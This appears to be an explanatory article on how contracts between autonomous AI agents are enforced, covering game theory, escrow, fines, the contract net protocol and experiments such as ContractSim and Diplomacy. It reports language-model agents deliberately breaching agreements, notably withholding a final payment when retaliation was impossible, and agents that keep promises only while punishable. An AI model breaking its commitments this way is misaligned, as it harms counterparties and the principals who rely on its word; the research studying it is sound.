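# How contracts between autonomous AI agents are enforced: code, natural language, reputation and sanctions

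## What a contract between AI agents is, and why it needs enforcing

An AI agent is a software system that chooses actions towards a goal. Most agents today are language models with access to tools such as a browser or a payment account. An agent usually acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents with different principals can make contracts to trade, delegate work to each other or share a resource. A contract here is an agreement, visible to all its parties, that sets out what each must do and may set out what happens if one does not. A party that fails to do what the contract requires is in breach, whether or not it intended to be. Enforcement is anything that makes breach impossible or leaves the party in breach worse off than if it had complied.

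Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect such dealings to become common. In one of their examples, two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One gives way in return for payment from the other, and can spend the money on a request that matters more to its user. In another example, a robot pays a second robot, which is closer to the job, for its time and energy. They also expect agents to transact too fast for direct human oversight, so often nobody will be there to stop a payment when the goods fail to arrive.

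### A deal that each side gains by breaking

Suppose a buyer's agent orders a cleaned dataset from a supplier's agent. The dataset is worth 10 to the buyer, the cleaning costs the supplier 4, and they agree on a price of 7. Payment and delivery happen at once, so neither side can wait to see what the other does. If both perform, the buyer gains 10 − 7 = 3 and the supplier gains 7 − 4 = 3. The table gives all four outcomes, with the buyer's payoff first.

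| | Supplier delivers | Supplier does not deliver |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays** | 3, 3 | −7, 7 |
| **Buyer does not pay** | 10, −4 | 0, 0 |

If the supplier delivers, the buyer gets 3 by paying and 10 by not paying. If the supplier does not deliver, the buyer loses 7 by paying and nothing by not paying. In both cases the buyer is better off by 7, the price, if it breaches. If the buyer pays, the supplier gets 3 by delivering and 7 by not delivering. If the buyer does not pay, the supplier loses 4 by delivering and nothing by not delivering. In both cases the supplier is better off by 4, the cost of the cleaning, if it breaches.

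Neither party performing is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Both would prefer 3 each to 0 each, but neither can bring that about alone. Game theorists call this a social dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting (taking the action that benefits it at the others' expense), but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. With two players and payoffs in this order, it is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950.

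Delivery creates the whole surplus of 6, and payment only moves 7 from one party to the other. A buyer that takes the data without paying therefore leaves the total unchanged. But if the supplier expects not to be paid, it declines to clean the data, and the surplus is lost.

This is clearer when the two sides act in turn, as they usually do. A supplier that must clean the data first has spent 4 before the buyer does anything, and the buyer then chooses between 3 and 10. This is the hold-up problem, in which one side spends first and depends on the other for its return. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who pays a contractor for a house that will not be ready for over a year. The side that acts second can also reopen the price instead of refusing outright. If the cleaned data is useful only to this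 buyer, the buyer can offer 1, and the supplier does better to accept (a loss of 3) than to walk away (a loss of 4).

A threat to punish non-payment is not credible if carrying it out would leave the supplier worse off. Suppose the supplier can spend 2 on a complaint that does 8 of damage to a buyer that has not paid. A buyer that believes the threat will pay, because paying leaves it with 3 and not paying leaves it with 10 − 8 = 2, and the plans "deliver, and complain if unpaid" and "pay on delivery" form a Nash equilibrium. But a supplier that has delivered and gone unpaid is already at −4, and complaining would take it to −6 for no return. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out plans that depend on such threats, because it requires each player's plan to be its best choice from every point the game could reach. If the supplier moves first and the parties deal only once, the subgame-perfect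 result is that the supplier does not deliver.

A promise that nothing enforces is cheap talk, meaning communication that anyone can send freely and that binds nobody. Cheap talk works well enough where interests coincide, such as in agreeing on a file format, but a buyer that doesn't mean to pay would promise payment just as a buyer that does would. Wyse and colleagues argue that this is a particular difficulty with AI agents, because someone can start or terminate an agent at will and it may never acquire the stable reputation that sustains reciprocity. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that keeping a contract can be rational for the parties jointly but not for either one individually, unless repeated dealing, reputation or a third party changes the incentives.

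### From proposal to remedy

A contract passes through up to five stages: proposal, acceptance, performance, verification and remedy. In the dataset deal, the buyer's agent might ask for customer records with no duplicate rows and offer 6, and the supplier's agent might counter with a price of 7 and delivery by Friday. Acceptance then fixes the terms. A record of it matters because, as Wyse and colleagues observe, an outside authority cannot intervene correctly unless it knows what the agents agreed to.

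Performance is the cleaning, the delivery and the payment. Sajja and colleagues model negotiation and performance as two linked games. In their model, a contract has no value in itself during negotiation, so a negotiator has to work out what the terms will be worth once prices move and some of the goods spoil. No contract covers everything that can happen before performance is complete, which is what economists mean by an incomplete contract.

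Verification determines whether performance matched the terms. A program can count duplicate rows, but deciding whether the records are "clean" in the sense the buyer meant takes judgement, and some faults may appear only when the buyer uses the data. Remedy is the response to a failure, and it need not be a punishment. *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions* (Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, 2007) gives each rule two separate entries, a sanction for the violator and a set of repairs that restore the system. If a supplier delivers late, fining it would be a sanction, and getting the data from another supplier would be a repair.

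### Preventing breach and deterring it

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as something that makes going back on one's word either impossible or significantly disadvantageous. Enforcement can therefore work by prevention, which removes the option to breach, or by deterrence, which leaves the option open but makes an agent worse off for taking it.

Escrow is a simple way to prevent breach in the dataset deal. The buyer's agent deposits 7 with a third party, which pays the supplier on delivery and otherwise returns the money. The supplier can see the deposit before it spends anything, and it then earns 3 if it delivers and 0 if it doesn't. This stops the buyer from taking the data without paying and the supplier from taking the money without delivering. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a current system that can hold payment this way until an agent proves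 it has completed the work.

Deterrence leaves all four outcomes possible but uses fines to change their payoffs. A fine must exceed the gain from breach, which is 7 for the buyer and 4 for the supplier. With a fine of 8 for any breach, a buyer that takes the data without paying ends with 2 instead of 10, and a supplier that takes the money without delivering ends with −1 instead of 7. Each side then does better by performing, whatever the other does. This assumes that an authority catches every breach. If it catches only half, the fines must exceed 14 for the buyer and 8 for the supplier to deter an agent that decides by average payoff. The agent must also have enough money to pay the fine.

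Researchers on multi-agent systems have long made the same distinction in different terms. In *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2006) call prevention "regimentation", a term they take from Jones and Sergot, and use "enforcement" only for checking and punishing, which is narrower than the usual sense of the word. They illustrate the difference with chess. A chess program rejects illegal moves, so its users cannot break the rules. Players at a real board can still move a rook like a bishop, perhaps to distract the opponent, but a referee who misses nothing will punish them. Under an ordinary referee they may get away with it, and only then does a player's record of honesty matter much.

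Prevention is probably the better choice where a program can easily check the terms, but it can also make a service worse. Grossi and colleagues give the example of a courier who must wait at the door until the addressee has opened the parcel and confirmed its condition. Nobody would unknowingly accept a damaged parcel, but the post would be slow and inconvenient for everyone. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, adds that hard constraints may be impossible to build, and that they prevent justified exceptions, such as a driver breaking the speed limit in an emergency. According to *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), when a rule protects a physical state, code can block a command that would violate the rule but cannot guarantee that the rule won't be violated. Escrow has a similar limit, since it can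 withhold payment for a missing dataset but cannot produce the dataset.

The weak point of deterrence is that it depends on how an agent responds to penalties. Designers of human institutions can guess fairly well how people will respond to a fine or a ban. Grossi and colleagues doubt that anyone can do the same for agents from many different developers. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) have since tested this doubt on language models in *Guardrails Between Agents*.

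*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes unilateral commitment devices, which one agent can set up alone by altering its own options or incentives, from multilateral ones, which need the consent of others. For example, a supplier could, without asking the buyer, post a bond that it forfeits if it fails to deliver, but both would have to agree to use escrow.

### The form of the terms and what makes them hold

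Discussions of machine contracts often confuse whether the terms are in code or in words with what makes the parties keep them. This may be partly because the familiar term "smart contract" refers to a program that both contains the terms and carries them out. A formal contract is one that a program can apply without interpretation, while a natural-language agreement is written in ordinary words that someone has to interpret. Either kind may or may not carry consequences for a party that breaks it.

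Experiments have produced all four combinations. Wyse and colleagues built two of them into one game, in which a pair of language-model agents cross a board of coloured squares and often need each other's chips to do so. In one version, the agreement becomes a structured record of which agent supplies the chip for which square, and the game transfers the chip when a player tries to move there. In another version, the agreement remains a conversation, but the game still carries it out automatically. On every turn, a judge model (a language model that decides what an agreement requires) reads the whole negotiation and rules on whether the agreement covers the move. If it does, the game transfers the chip.

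The other two combinations appear in the work of Sajja and colleagues. Their agents negotiate a catering contract in plain English, and nothing in the basic game compels them to keep it. The researchers also translate the contract into a formal constraint, a function that returns 1 if a course of events satisfies the terms and 0 otherwise. They use this constraint to score the agents and to build rational players for comparison. It is precise, but it does not prevent the agents from breaching the contract.

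An experiment that compares self-executing code with an unenforced promise varies both how precise the terms are and whether they are executed automatically. If the code does better, the experiment cannot show how much each difference contributed.

### From the contract net to language models

Contracts between programs are older than language models. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a way for computers on a network to share out work. Its example is a set of sensors that map vehicle traffic. A node with a task, the manager, announces the task with a deadline and the conditions a bidder must meet. Eligible nodes reply with bids that list their position and sensors. The manager awards the contract, and the contractor sends reports until it finishes or the manager terminates the job. Bids are binding, but there is no penalty for failure. If the manager detects that a contractor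 has failed, it announces the task again.

That was enough because nobody in the network had anything to gain by cheating. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) points out that a manager could cancel a half-finished job without compensation only because the nodes were not self-interested. Sandholm and Lesser studied software that negotiates for different companies, a setting in which contracts had traditionally been binding whatever happened later. One way to loosen such a contract is a contingency clause, a term that applies only if a stated event occurs. They saw three difficulties with these clauses: the parties may not know which events to list, the combinations of events become too numerous to manage, and a party that alone can observe an event may lie about it.

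*Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1996) proposed that either party may leave a contract at any time by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. Suppose the dataset contract has an exit penalty of 4, and before work starts another customer offers the supplier, which has time for only one job, 12 for the same cleaning. The supplier leaves and makes 4, after subtracting the cleaning cost of 4 and the penalty of 4 from the new price. The buyer gets no data but receives 4, more than the gain of 3 it had expected. Both are better off than if the contract had bound them. However, a party that wants to leave may hold on in the hope that the other will leave first and pay. Sandholm and Lesser proved that, even so, exit penalties can raise both parties' expected payoffs and make deals possible that fully binding contracts cannot. Payment of the penalty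 still has to be enforced.

In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh (1999) defines a commitment C(x, y, G, p), which binds a debtor x to a creditor y to bring about a condition p within a group G. In the dataset deal, x is the supplier, y the buyer, p the delivery of clean data, and G perhaps the marketplace where they met. The debtor discharges the commitment by bringing about p, or can cancel it if the group's policies permit. The creditor or the group can release the debtor, and other operations transfer the debt or the claim to another agent. Singh treats the group as the court of appeals for disputes between debtor and creditor. Whether p holds depends on the state of the world, not on what an agent believes, unless p itself concerns beliefs. A third party can therefore, in principle, decide whether the supplier delivered without inspecting the supplier's internal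 workings.

Research on norms, the rules for what agents must and must not do, turned such ideas into running software. Aldewereld and colleagues started from electronic institutions, in which each agent communicates through a "governor", a program that forwards only the messages the rules allow at that moment. They found this purely preventive approach too restrictive, so they added constraints that detect violations and rules that oblige an enforcing agent to respond. In their toy example, an agent that smokes loses 50 credits.

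Grossi and colleagues noticed a regress in this kind of arrangement. A referee may break the rule that requires them to punish violations, so a chess tournament has a committee above the referee. The regress ends only at a level where violation is impossible or goes unpunished. They thought one level of enforcement would be enough for software, since an institution's designer would program its enforcers to obey, but allowed that this might change if institutions hired outside agents as enforcers. A judge model from an outside developer comes close to that case.

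In most of this early work people wrote the terms in advance, or at least the slots that the terms had to fit. A user of the contract net had to supply the vocabulary for each new kind of task. Language models lifted that restriction. Agents that negotiate in ordinary language can agree on obligations that change over time, on contingencies and on assurances of quality, as Sajja and colleagues note, where earlier systems dealt mostly in prices and quantities. The dataset agents could settle in a few messages that the supplier will take reasonable care to remove personal details, and will halve the price if one of its sources withdraws permission. No programmer need have foreseen either term. (Agents trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward, also make contracts, but these are typically formal ones in which the agents bargain over a number in a fixed template.)

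*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that older research could assume agents had a designed mechanism for handling norms, because the experimenters had built the agents. With a language model, the researcher may not know the mechanism. Smith could rely on a sensor node to honour its bid because it was programmed to, but people have to find out by experiment whether a language-model agent will pay for a dataset once it has the file.

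## Whether AI agents keep agreements that nothing enforces

The fullest test of this question so far is ContractSim, a catering game by Sajja and colleagues. The two players, a customer and a caterer, have an 11-week contract. Their only protection is self-help. In the tests of performance, every contract allowed a party to stop performing once the other had breached.

### How ContractSim defines compliance

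Sajja and colleagues treat a contract as a constraint on the parties' joint behaviour. Let π be a pair of policies, one for each party, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. Let C(τ) be their formal constraint, which equals 1 when a course of events τ satisfies the terms. The pair complies with the contract if

P(C(τ) = 1 | π) ≥ 1 − ε.

With ε set at 0.05, a pair of policies complies if it would satisfy the terms at least 95 times in 100. A caterer needs this kind of allowance because it can order plenty of tomatoes and receive only half of them. The allowance applies to plans but not to the scoring of individual games, where any shortfall that the terms do not excuse counts as a breach, even if bad luck caused it.

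The agents play against three programmed reference players. The *complier* earns as much as it can within the contract and keeps performing no matter what the other side does. The *exploiter* makes the most profitable reply to a complier, which in this game is to do nothing. A caterer that will be paid regardless does best to buy no ingredients, and a customer that will get the food regardless does best to pay nothing. For customers this is only approximately true, since a caterer that runs out of cash cannot keep cooking. The *conditional complier* performs until it sees the other side breach, then stops for good.

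The customer pays in the six odd-numbered weeks, and the caterer delivers in the five even-numbered ones. The customer has $200 to spend, and the caterer starts with $20 or $40. In the most uncertain settings, the price of mozzarella jumps between $1 and $3, an order for six units may bring only three for the full price, and up to two units of each ingredient spoil between deliveries. Only the caterer sees any of this. Once the contract begins, the parties cannot renegotiate or talk, and there are no refunds.

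### What the agents agreed to

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in all nine pairings, three times in each of six settings, and reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. To value each contract, Sajja and colleagues compared what each side could expect if both were conditional compliers with what it could expect from no deal. By this measure, 84.9% of the contracts benefited both sides, so in about one in seven an agent signed a contract that was worse for it than no deal.

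Uncertainty caused most of the trouble. In the setting with the most randomness and the least money at stake, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that were good for both sides on average. A simple program that lowers its demands as the deadline approaches could still find mutually beneficial contracts in that setting, without either side disclosing its private information.

None of the 159 contracts included a clause for short deliveries, such as one letting the caterer make up the shortfall in the following round. The agents wrote such contingency clauses only when a line in the prompt suggested it, and even then the clauses did little to improve the parties' chances of being able to keep the contract.

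### What they did once they had a contract

A badly negotiated contract may be impossible to keep, so the researchers tested how models carry out contracts separately from how they negotiate them. They generated 180 contracts of varying difficulty and gave each one to a fresh copy of a model, with a prompt saying that it had negotiated the terms. Each model played both roles against all three reference players, in 3,240 of the 4,860 games. In the rest, the reference players played each other.

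The table shows how often each model breached first against the conditional complier, a partner that would otherwise have performed to the end. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, read the agents' reasoning and classified each breach as deliberate, a planning failure or a misreading of the terms. The last column is the product of the two figures before it.

| Role | Model | Games with a breach | Deliberate share | Games with a deliberate breach (approx.) |
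|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 89.6% | 24% |
| Customer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 96.3% | 43% |
| Customer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 94.9% | 85% |
| Caterer | Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 89.3% | 37% |
| Caterer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | 27.6% | 4% |
| Caterer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | 50.0% | 14% |

The range of 16% to 90% therefore includes accidents. As a caterer, Gemini usually meant to comply but ran out of ingredients or cash. The 85% figure is also less certain than it looks, because 63 of GPT's 162 breaches as a customer had no usable reasoning, and the calculation assumes they were like the others. Still, customers had little to plan beyond paying on time, and nearly all their classified breaches were deliberate. *Empty Commitments* (2026) covers a different fault, in which an agent promises something its tools never allowed it to do, so the promise is defective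 whatever the agent intends.

GPT typically withheld the last payment. That payment is due in week 11, a week after the final delivery, so the caterer has nothing left to withhold in return. In one of the test contracts, the six payments are $62, $68, $12, $31, $1 and $6, so a customer that skips the last one keeps $6 of the $180 total. On average, GPT finished $22 better off than a conditional complier in the same position.

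When Claude was the caterer, it sometimes reasoned about costs in a similar way. In one game, it delivered on time until its ingredients would have cost more than the remaining payments, and it stopped for that reason. Claude and GPT made more profit as caterers than the conditional complier did, while Gemini made less.

In the settings with random events, the agents breached about as often when a careful caterer had a 95% chance of satisfying the terms as when it had a 55% chance, so difficulty does not explain the breaches. Clauses that forgave a short delivery did little to reduce them. The agents did notice what the contract required of others. When an exploiter breached first, they stopped performing in at least 89.5% of games, although Claude as a caterer lost about $20 on average before it stopped.

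### Obedience or disposition

The prompt told each agent to perform the contract in a way that maximised its utility or profit, and told customers that $0 was a valid payment. An agent that follows these instructions should skip the last payment, so the breaches are weak evidence that the models tend to break agreements.

Sajja and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt without changing the game. One version told the agent to avoid breaching first and to plan ahead so that it would not be forced to. Another said that the game was repeated and that the agent might lose future contracts with the same partner if it breached. These additions cut the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, whereas advice to plan ahead and consider several outcomes made no significant difference. With both sentences in the prompt, customers earned roughly what a conditional complier earns, and caterers earned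 considerably less.

The large effect of that one sentence suggests that obedience explains much of the result. It can't explain all of it, because the three models had the same instructions and behaved very differently. As a customer, Claude committed no unprovoked breach in nearly three-quarters of its games, although every dollar of a final payment lowered its score. Something in the model inclined it to keep the contract despite the instruction, and this inclination was apparently weaker in GPT. Measuring it would require agents whose prompt simply asks them to carry out the contract for a client, and ContractSim has no such condition.

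Other experiments are similarly ambiguous. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned nine models a public announcement in a one-off game and asked what they would do. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, but they had not chosen it, and the rules told them to maximise their payout. Yet they did not simply maximise it, since they took an available profitable deviation in 72.9% of cases where it would not harm the group and in 38.4% where it would. Part of this gap may reflect how hard the different games were.

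In a second experiment, the agents chose their own announcements over ten rounds. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the rate of broken announcements ranged across games from 0% to 61.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 10.2% to 98.6% for Llama-4-Maverick. In a game where five diners split the bill, the Llama agents repeatedly broke their announcements in a way that left everyone better off, by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. But when one Llama agent played with four Claude agents, it tended to act on what the others announced, and earned 0.02 a round to their 2.62. None of these announcements was a contract, because nobody had given anything in exchange for them.

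*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) gives more direct support to the obedience reading. In simulated workplace chats, larger models and models that reason before they answer would drop a promise when anyone directly told them to, not just the person they had promised. Nearly all the models also obeyed a bystander who reinstated a promise. This looks more like a failure to distinguish a commitment from the latest instruction than like dishonesty.

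The distinction may not matter much to a supplier that has to deliver first. The supplier cannot see the buyer's prompt, and a principal who wants a good deal may well write one like ContractSim's.

### Whether keeping one's word can be rational anyway

Some philosophers dispute the view, suggested so far, that breaching a contract serves an agent's own interests, at least when the contract is a one-off. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) responds to Hobbes's "Foole", who in effect grants that it is rational to make agreements but asks why anyone should keep them when they would gain by breaking them. Gauthier compares a straightforward maximiser, who always does whatever benefits it most, with a constrained maximiser, who is disposed to hold back for the sake of a fair and mutually beneficial outcome. He argues that the constrained maximiser can expect to do better because others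 who recognise the disposition will cooperate with it. In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, McClennen (1988) points out that one can accept this argument without accepting Gauthier's account of what makes a bargain fair.

McClennen himself proposes resolute choice, in which an agent compares complete plans, adopts the best one and carries it out, even if it could later gain more by departing from it. Sajja and colleagues prove that a resolute agent will keep its contracts under certain conditions. In the dataset deal, for example, if the supplier must deliver first but can see what the buyer plans to do, it will deliver only to a buyer that plans to pay. The buyer gets 3 if it plans to pay and 0 if it doesn't. A resolute buyer therefore plans to pay and does so, although after delivery it could get 10 by keeping the money.

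The supplier must be good at detecting a buyer's plan to cheat. If it detects such a plan with probability q and otherwise delivers, cheating earns the buyer 10(1 − q) on average, which is less than 3 only if q is above 0.7.

The proof also requires that cheating leave the victim worse off than no deal, but a small breach need not do that. If the buyer plans to pay 5 instead of 7, the supplier still makes 1 and does better to accept, while the buyer gets 5 instead of 3. Sajja and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that conditional compliance cannot close it when the breach comes late, because the victim has little left to withhold. GPT's skipped payment came as late as possible and was probably also small enough to leave the victim better off than no deal, since a conditionally complying caterer made $49 on average when both sides performed, more than twice what GPT gained by breaching.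 Resolute choice, as Sajja and colleagues formalise it, may therefore permit the most common breach in their experiment.

An older objection is that it is hard to see why a rational agent should still pay after delivery. The disposition to pay was worth having because it got the buyer the data, but paying now costs 7 and brings nothing back. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen answers that the later self is not completely independent of the earlier one, and has its own incentive to honour the earlier resolve where resolute choice gives the best outcome. That is easier to accept for a person with a lifetime of such choices ahead than for a copy of a model that runs for one contract. Franssen (1994) raises a separate problem in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, arguing that Gauthier's reasoning works only for a single actor who joins a population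 of simple rule-followers, and not for one among other rational actors.

Part of the older objection may not apply to software, because a developer can fix an agent's disposition in advance so that it cannot reconsider later. Sajja and colleagues also suggest that one AI agent might predict another by simulating it. But the supplier would have to simulate the agent together with its private instructions, and the prompt experiments show how much a single sentence in those instructions can change an agent's behavior. The performance tests in ContractSim also gave agents no opportunity to benefit from resolute choice. Each agent took over a contract that was already in force, so a commitment to comply could not help it win anyone's agreement.

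### Breach in the game of Diplomacy

An earlier experiment shows how an agent whose only goal is to win breaks agreements. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They may agree on moves before each turn, but they don't have to keep those agreements. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) started with agents that had learned the game from human play and reinforcement learning but could not communicate. They then let pairs of agents make formal contracts listing the moves each could make on the next turn.

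When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not. The researchers then introduced "deviators", which made contracts in the same way but chose their moves freely. The more sophisticated deviators assumed that their partners would keep the contract and chose the best response. They won two to three times as often as the agents that kept their contracts.

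Kramár and colleagues tried two defences against players that broke contracts ("deviators"). Some agents refused to negotiate any further with a deviator, which reduced or reversed the deviators' advantage. Others, the "sanctioning agents", attacked the deviator. They switched from maximising their own chance of winning to maximising that chance minus the deviator's. When most of the players were sanctioning agents, deviators won less often than the sanctioning agents did.

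The researchers then tuned a deviator to do as well as possible against six sanctioning agents. It kept every contract until the gain from a breach rose above one threshold and its opponents' ability to retaliate fell below another. The best version kept at least 99.7% of its contracts. When contracts were promises of peace, it first broke one at turn 82 on average, in games of about 101 turns, and it won 53% of those games. Overall, it won only 1.7% more often than a sanctioning agent.

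This agent was almost perfectly honest, but only because its opponents could usually punish it. It broke its word late in the game, when they no longer could, much as GPT did in week 11 of the catering contract. Attacking a deviator also lowers an agent's own chance of winning, so agents that keep learning have a reason to stop punishing. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was close to an equilibrium but not at one.

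## Contracts that transfer reward between agents

A victim that attacks a deviator in Diplomacy makes a sacrifice to punish it. An automatic fine, paid to the victim by the party in breach, would avoid that sacrifice. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) gave learning agents contracts with automatic transfers of this kind. Each agent tries to maximize a numerical score called reward, and a contract transfers some of that reward from one agent to another.

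### How the contracts work

The agents play a Markov game. At each step they all act at once, each receives a reward, and the game moves to a new state that depends on the old state and on what they did. Without a contract, agent i receives R_i(s, a) when the state is s and the agents' joint action is a. A contract θ changes this to

R_i(s, a) + θ_i(s, a), where θ_1(s, a) + … + θ_n(s, a) = 0.

The transfers sum to zero, so a contract only redistributes reward. Before the game starts, one agent proposes a contract and each of the others accepts or refuses. If all accept, the transfers apply throughout the game. If any agent refuses, all the agents play for the original rewards.

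Christoffersen and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which a defector pays the other player a fine of 1.5. The table applies that fine to a common set of payoffs for the game, with player 1's payoff first.

| Outcome | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Only player 1 defects | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Only player 2 defects | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
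| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Without the contract, each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. The contract turns that gain into a loss of 0.5, so both cooperate and the fine is never imposed. Any fine above 1 would have the same effect.

In the dataset deal, the fines must again exceed 7 for the buyer and 4 for the supplier. If they are 8 and 5, each payable to the other side, the payoffs become:

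| | Supplier delivers | Supplier does not deliver |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **Buyer does not pay** | 2, 4 | −3, 3 |

Each side now earns 1 more if it performs, whatever the other does. But a supplier that delivers and goes unpaid ends up with 4, compared with 3 if the buyer had paid, so it might be tempted to obstruct the payment. Any fine large enough to deter the buyer creates this problem, because it exceeds the unpaid price. Sending part of the fine to a third party would avoid it.

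### Why rational agents would reach the best total

The main theorem is that, if the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises total welfare, meaning the sum of the agents' rewards. This is a strong result because it covers every such equilibrium, whereas repeated dealing, for example, can make cooperation an equilibrium but usually leaves bad equilibria in place.

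Let W be the highest total the group can reach, and let v_j be what agent j would get without a contract. Agent j refuses any contract that would leave it with less than v_j, so the proposer cannot get more than W minus the sum of the other agents' v_j. In the dataset deal, W is 6 and each side gets 0 without a contract, so the proposer can get at most 6.

The proposer can also get as close to this cap as it likes. It proposes a contract in which the fine for departing from the best joint plan is larger than the gain from departing, and adjusts the payments to leave each of the other agents just above v_j. For example, if the buyer proposes, it can ask for a rebate of slightly less than 3 on the price of 7. The supplier still makes slightly more than nothing, so it accepts.

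When such contracts are available, a rational proposer will not accept less than the cap, which is W minus the sum of the others' v_j. Each of the others gets at least v_j, so all the agents' rewards add up to at least W. Since W is the maximum total reward, the agents must be playing the best joint plan.

The argument omits a case in which it is also an equilibrium for every agent to refuse the proposal. If two or more agents vote simultaneously and each expects another to refuse, none can change the result by accepting. Having them vote in turn would remove this equilibrium.

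### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem covers games in which everyone observes the full state. In the catering game ContractSim, only the caterer saw ingredient prices and spoilage, so a transfer could not reliably depend on them. A proposer that doesn't know the others' v_j may also ask for too much and be refused. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) proves a weaker result for games with hidden information, that a richer set of contracts leads to higher welfare.

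Observation helps only if the contract also defines what counts as a deviation from the agreed plan. A contract that fines the supplier for duplicate rows still lets it save effort by allowing other faults that the contract doesn't penalize.

These contracts also require that an agent can transfer enough reward to offset the temptation to defect, even if it has little in its account, and that a unit of reward is worth about as much to the recipient as to the giver. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that includes payment contracts among language models, notes that such transfers are often not viable, for example when one party is emotionally attached to the item it would hand over.

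Even where all this holds, the theorem does not guarantee a fair division, because the proposer takes the whole surplus. In the dataset deal, the effective price would be just above 4 if the buyer proposed and just below 10 if the supplier did. A lopsided bargain is also harder to enforce. If the supplier made almost nothing by delivering, it would gain almost 7 by keeping the money and delivering nothing, so its fine would have to be about 7 instead of just over 4.

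*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) found that simple contracts designed to be fair could divide rewards more evenly in small social dilemmas without lowering the total. But the party offering those contracts cared about fairness, and a self-interested party has no reason to care about it.

### When every agent can make offers

The theorem also depends on having a single proposer, and Christoffersen and colleagues give a counterexample with two. Economists already knew of this difficulty. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) studied games in which each player can make binding promises to pay the others, depending on what everyone does, without needing their consent.

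In one example, two players decide whether to contribute to a public good. Each gets 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, the contributor gets −1 and the other gets 4. If each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, then both contributing is an equilibrium, which appears to solve the problem.

But one player can do better by changing its promise to a payment of slightly more than 1 for each contribution, including its own. It would now have to make an extra payment if it contributed, so it has in effect committed itself not to contribute. The other player gets slightly more than 0 by contributing alone and 0 by not contributing, so it contributes. The player that changed its promise ends up with almost 3 instead of 2, while the total falls from 4 to 3. Either player could do this, and no outcome gives both of them 3, so no stable pair of promises leads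 both to contribute.

Promises can even damage a game that already had a good equilibrium. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows this with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. The best total is 3, when the first driver swerves and gets 1 while the second goes straight and gets 2. The first driver promises to pay the second 20 if that outcome occurs. The first driver will then certainly not swerve, so the second swerves instead. The first driver gets 2 and never pays the 20, and the second gets 0.

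A single proposer cannot do this if its partners have a veto, because they would refuse. The protection lasts only if nobody can add promises after signing. Jackson and Wilkie suggest a clause that forbids any other contract between the same parties. Such a clause may be hard to police among AI agents on an open market, because they could make a side deal in seconds without telling anyone.

Geffner and colleagues propose making promises in small steps instead. In each round, every player may add a binding promise up to a fixed cap, and the rounds continue only while all agree. In one example, two players get nothing if both choose A, and 10 and −3 if both choose B. If only one chooses B, both lose 2. The first player promises the second 1 more each round for the outcome (B, B), so that after six rounds they would get 4 and 3 from it. If either player deviates from this plan, the promises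 stop and both play A. No single promise of 1 is large enough to make B the better choice when the other player chooses A, so the threat to return to A remains credible.

Geffner and colleagues prove that, with a small enough cap, this protocol can support any division of the maximum total that leaves every player better off than in the original equilibrium, provided that equilibrium survives small changes in the payoffs. Unlike the single-proposer theorem, this result permits an equal split. They suggest fixing a default division in advance, because the result does not guarantee that the players will find an equal split.

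Group size also matters, though not always in the same direction. Jackson and Wilkie found that good outcomes are much easier to support with three or more players. A player can promise to pay a large sum M to each of two others if it misbehaves. To cancel this commitment, one of those two would have to pay back 2M after receiving only M. The third player only needs to receive promises, which makes it much like an escrow agent.

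Paltseva and Ellingsen, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, found that negotiations among more than two parties can fail when participation is voluntary, because some parties stay out and benefit from what the others agree. Christoffersen and colleagues avoid this by cancelling the contract for everyone if any agent refuses it. In a group of eight, one agent can then block a contract that the other seven want.

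### Gifts, binding actions and shares of reward

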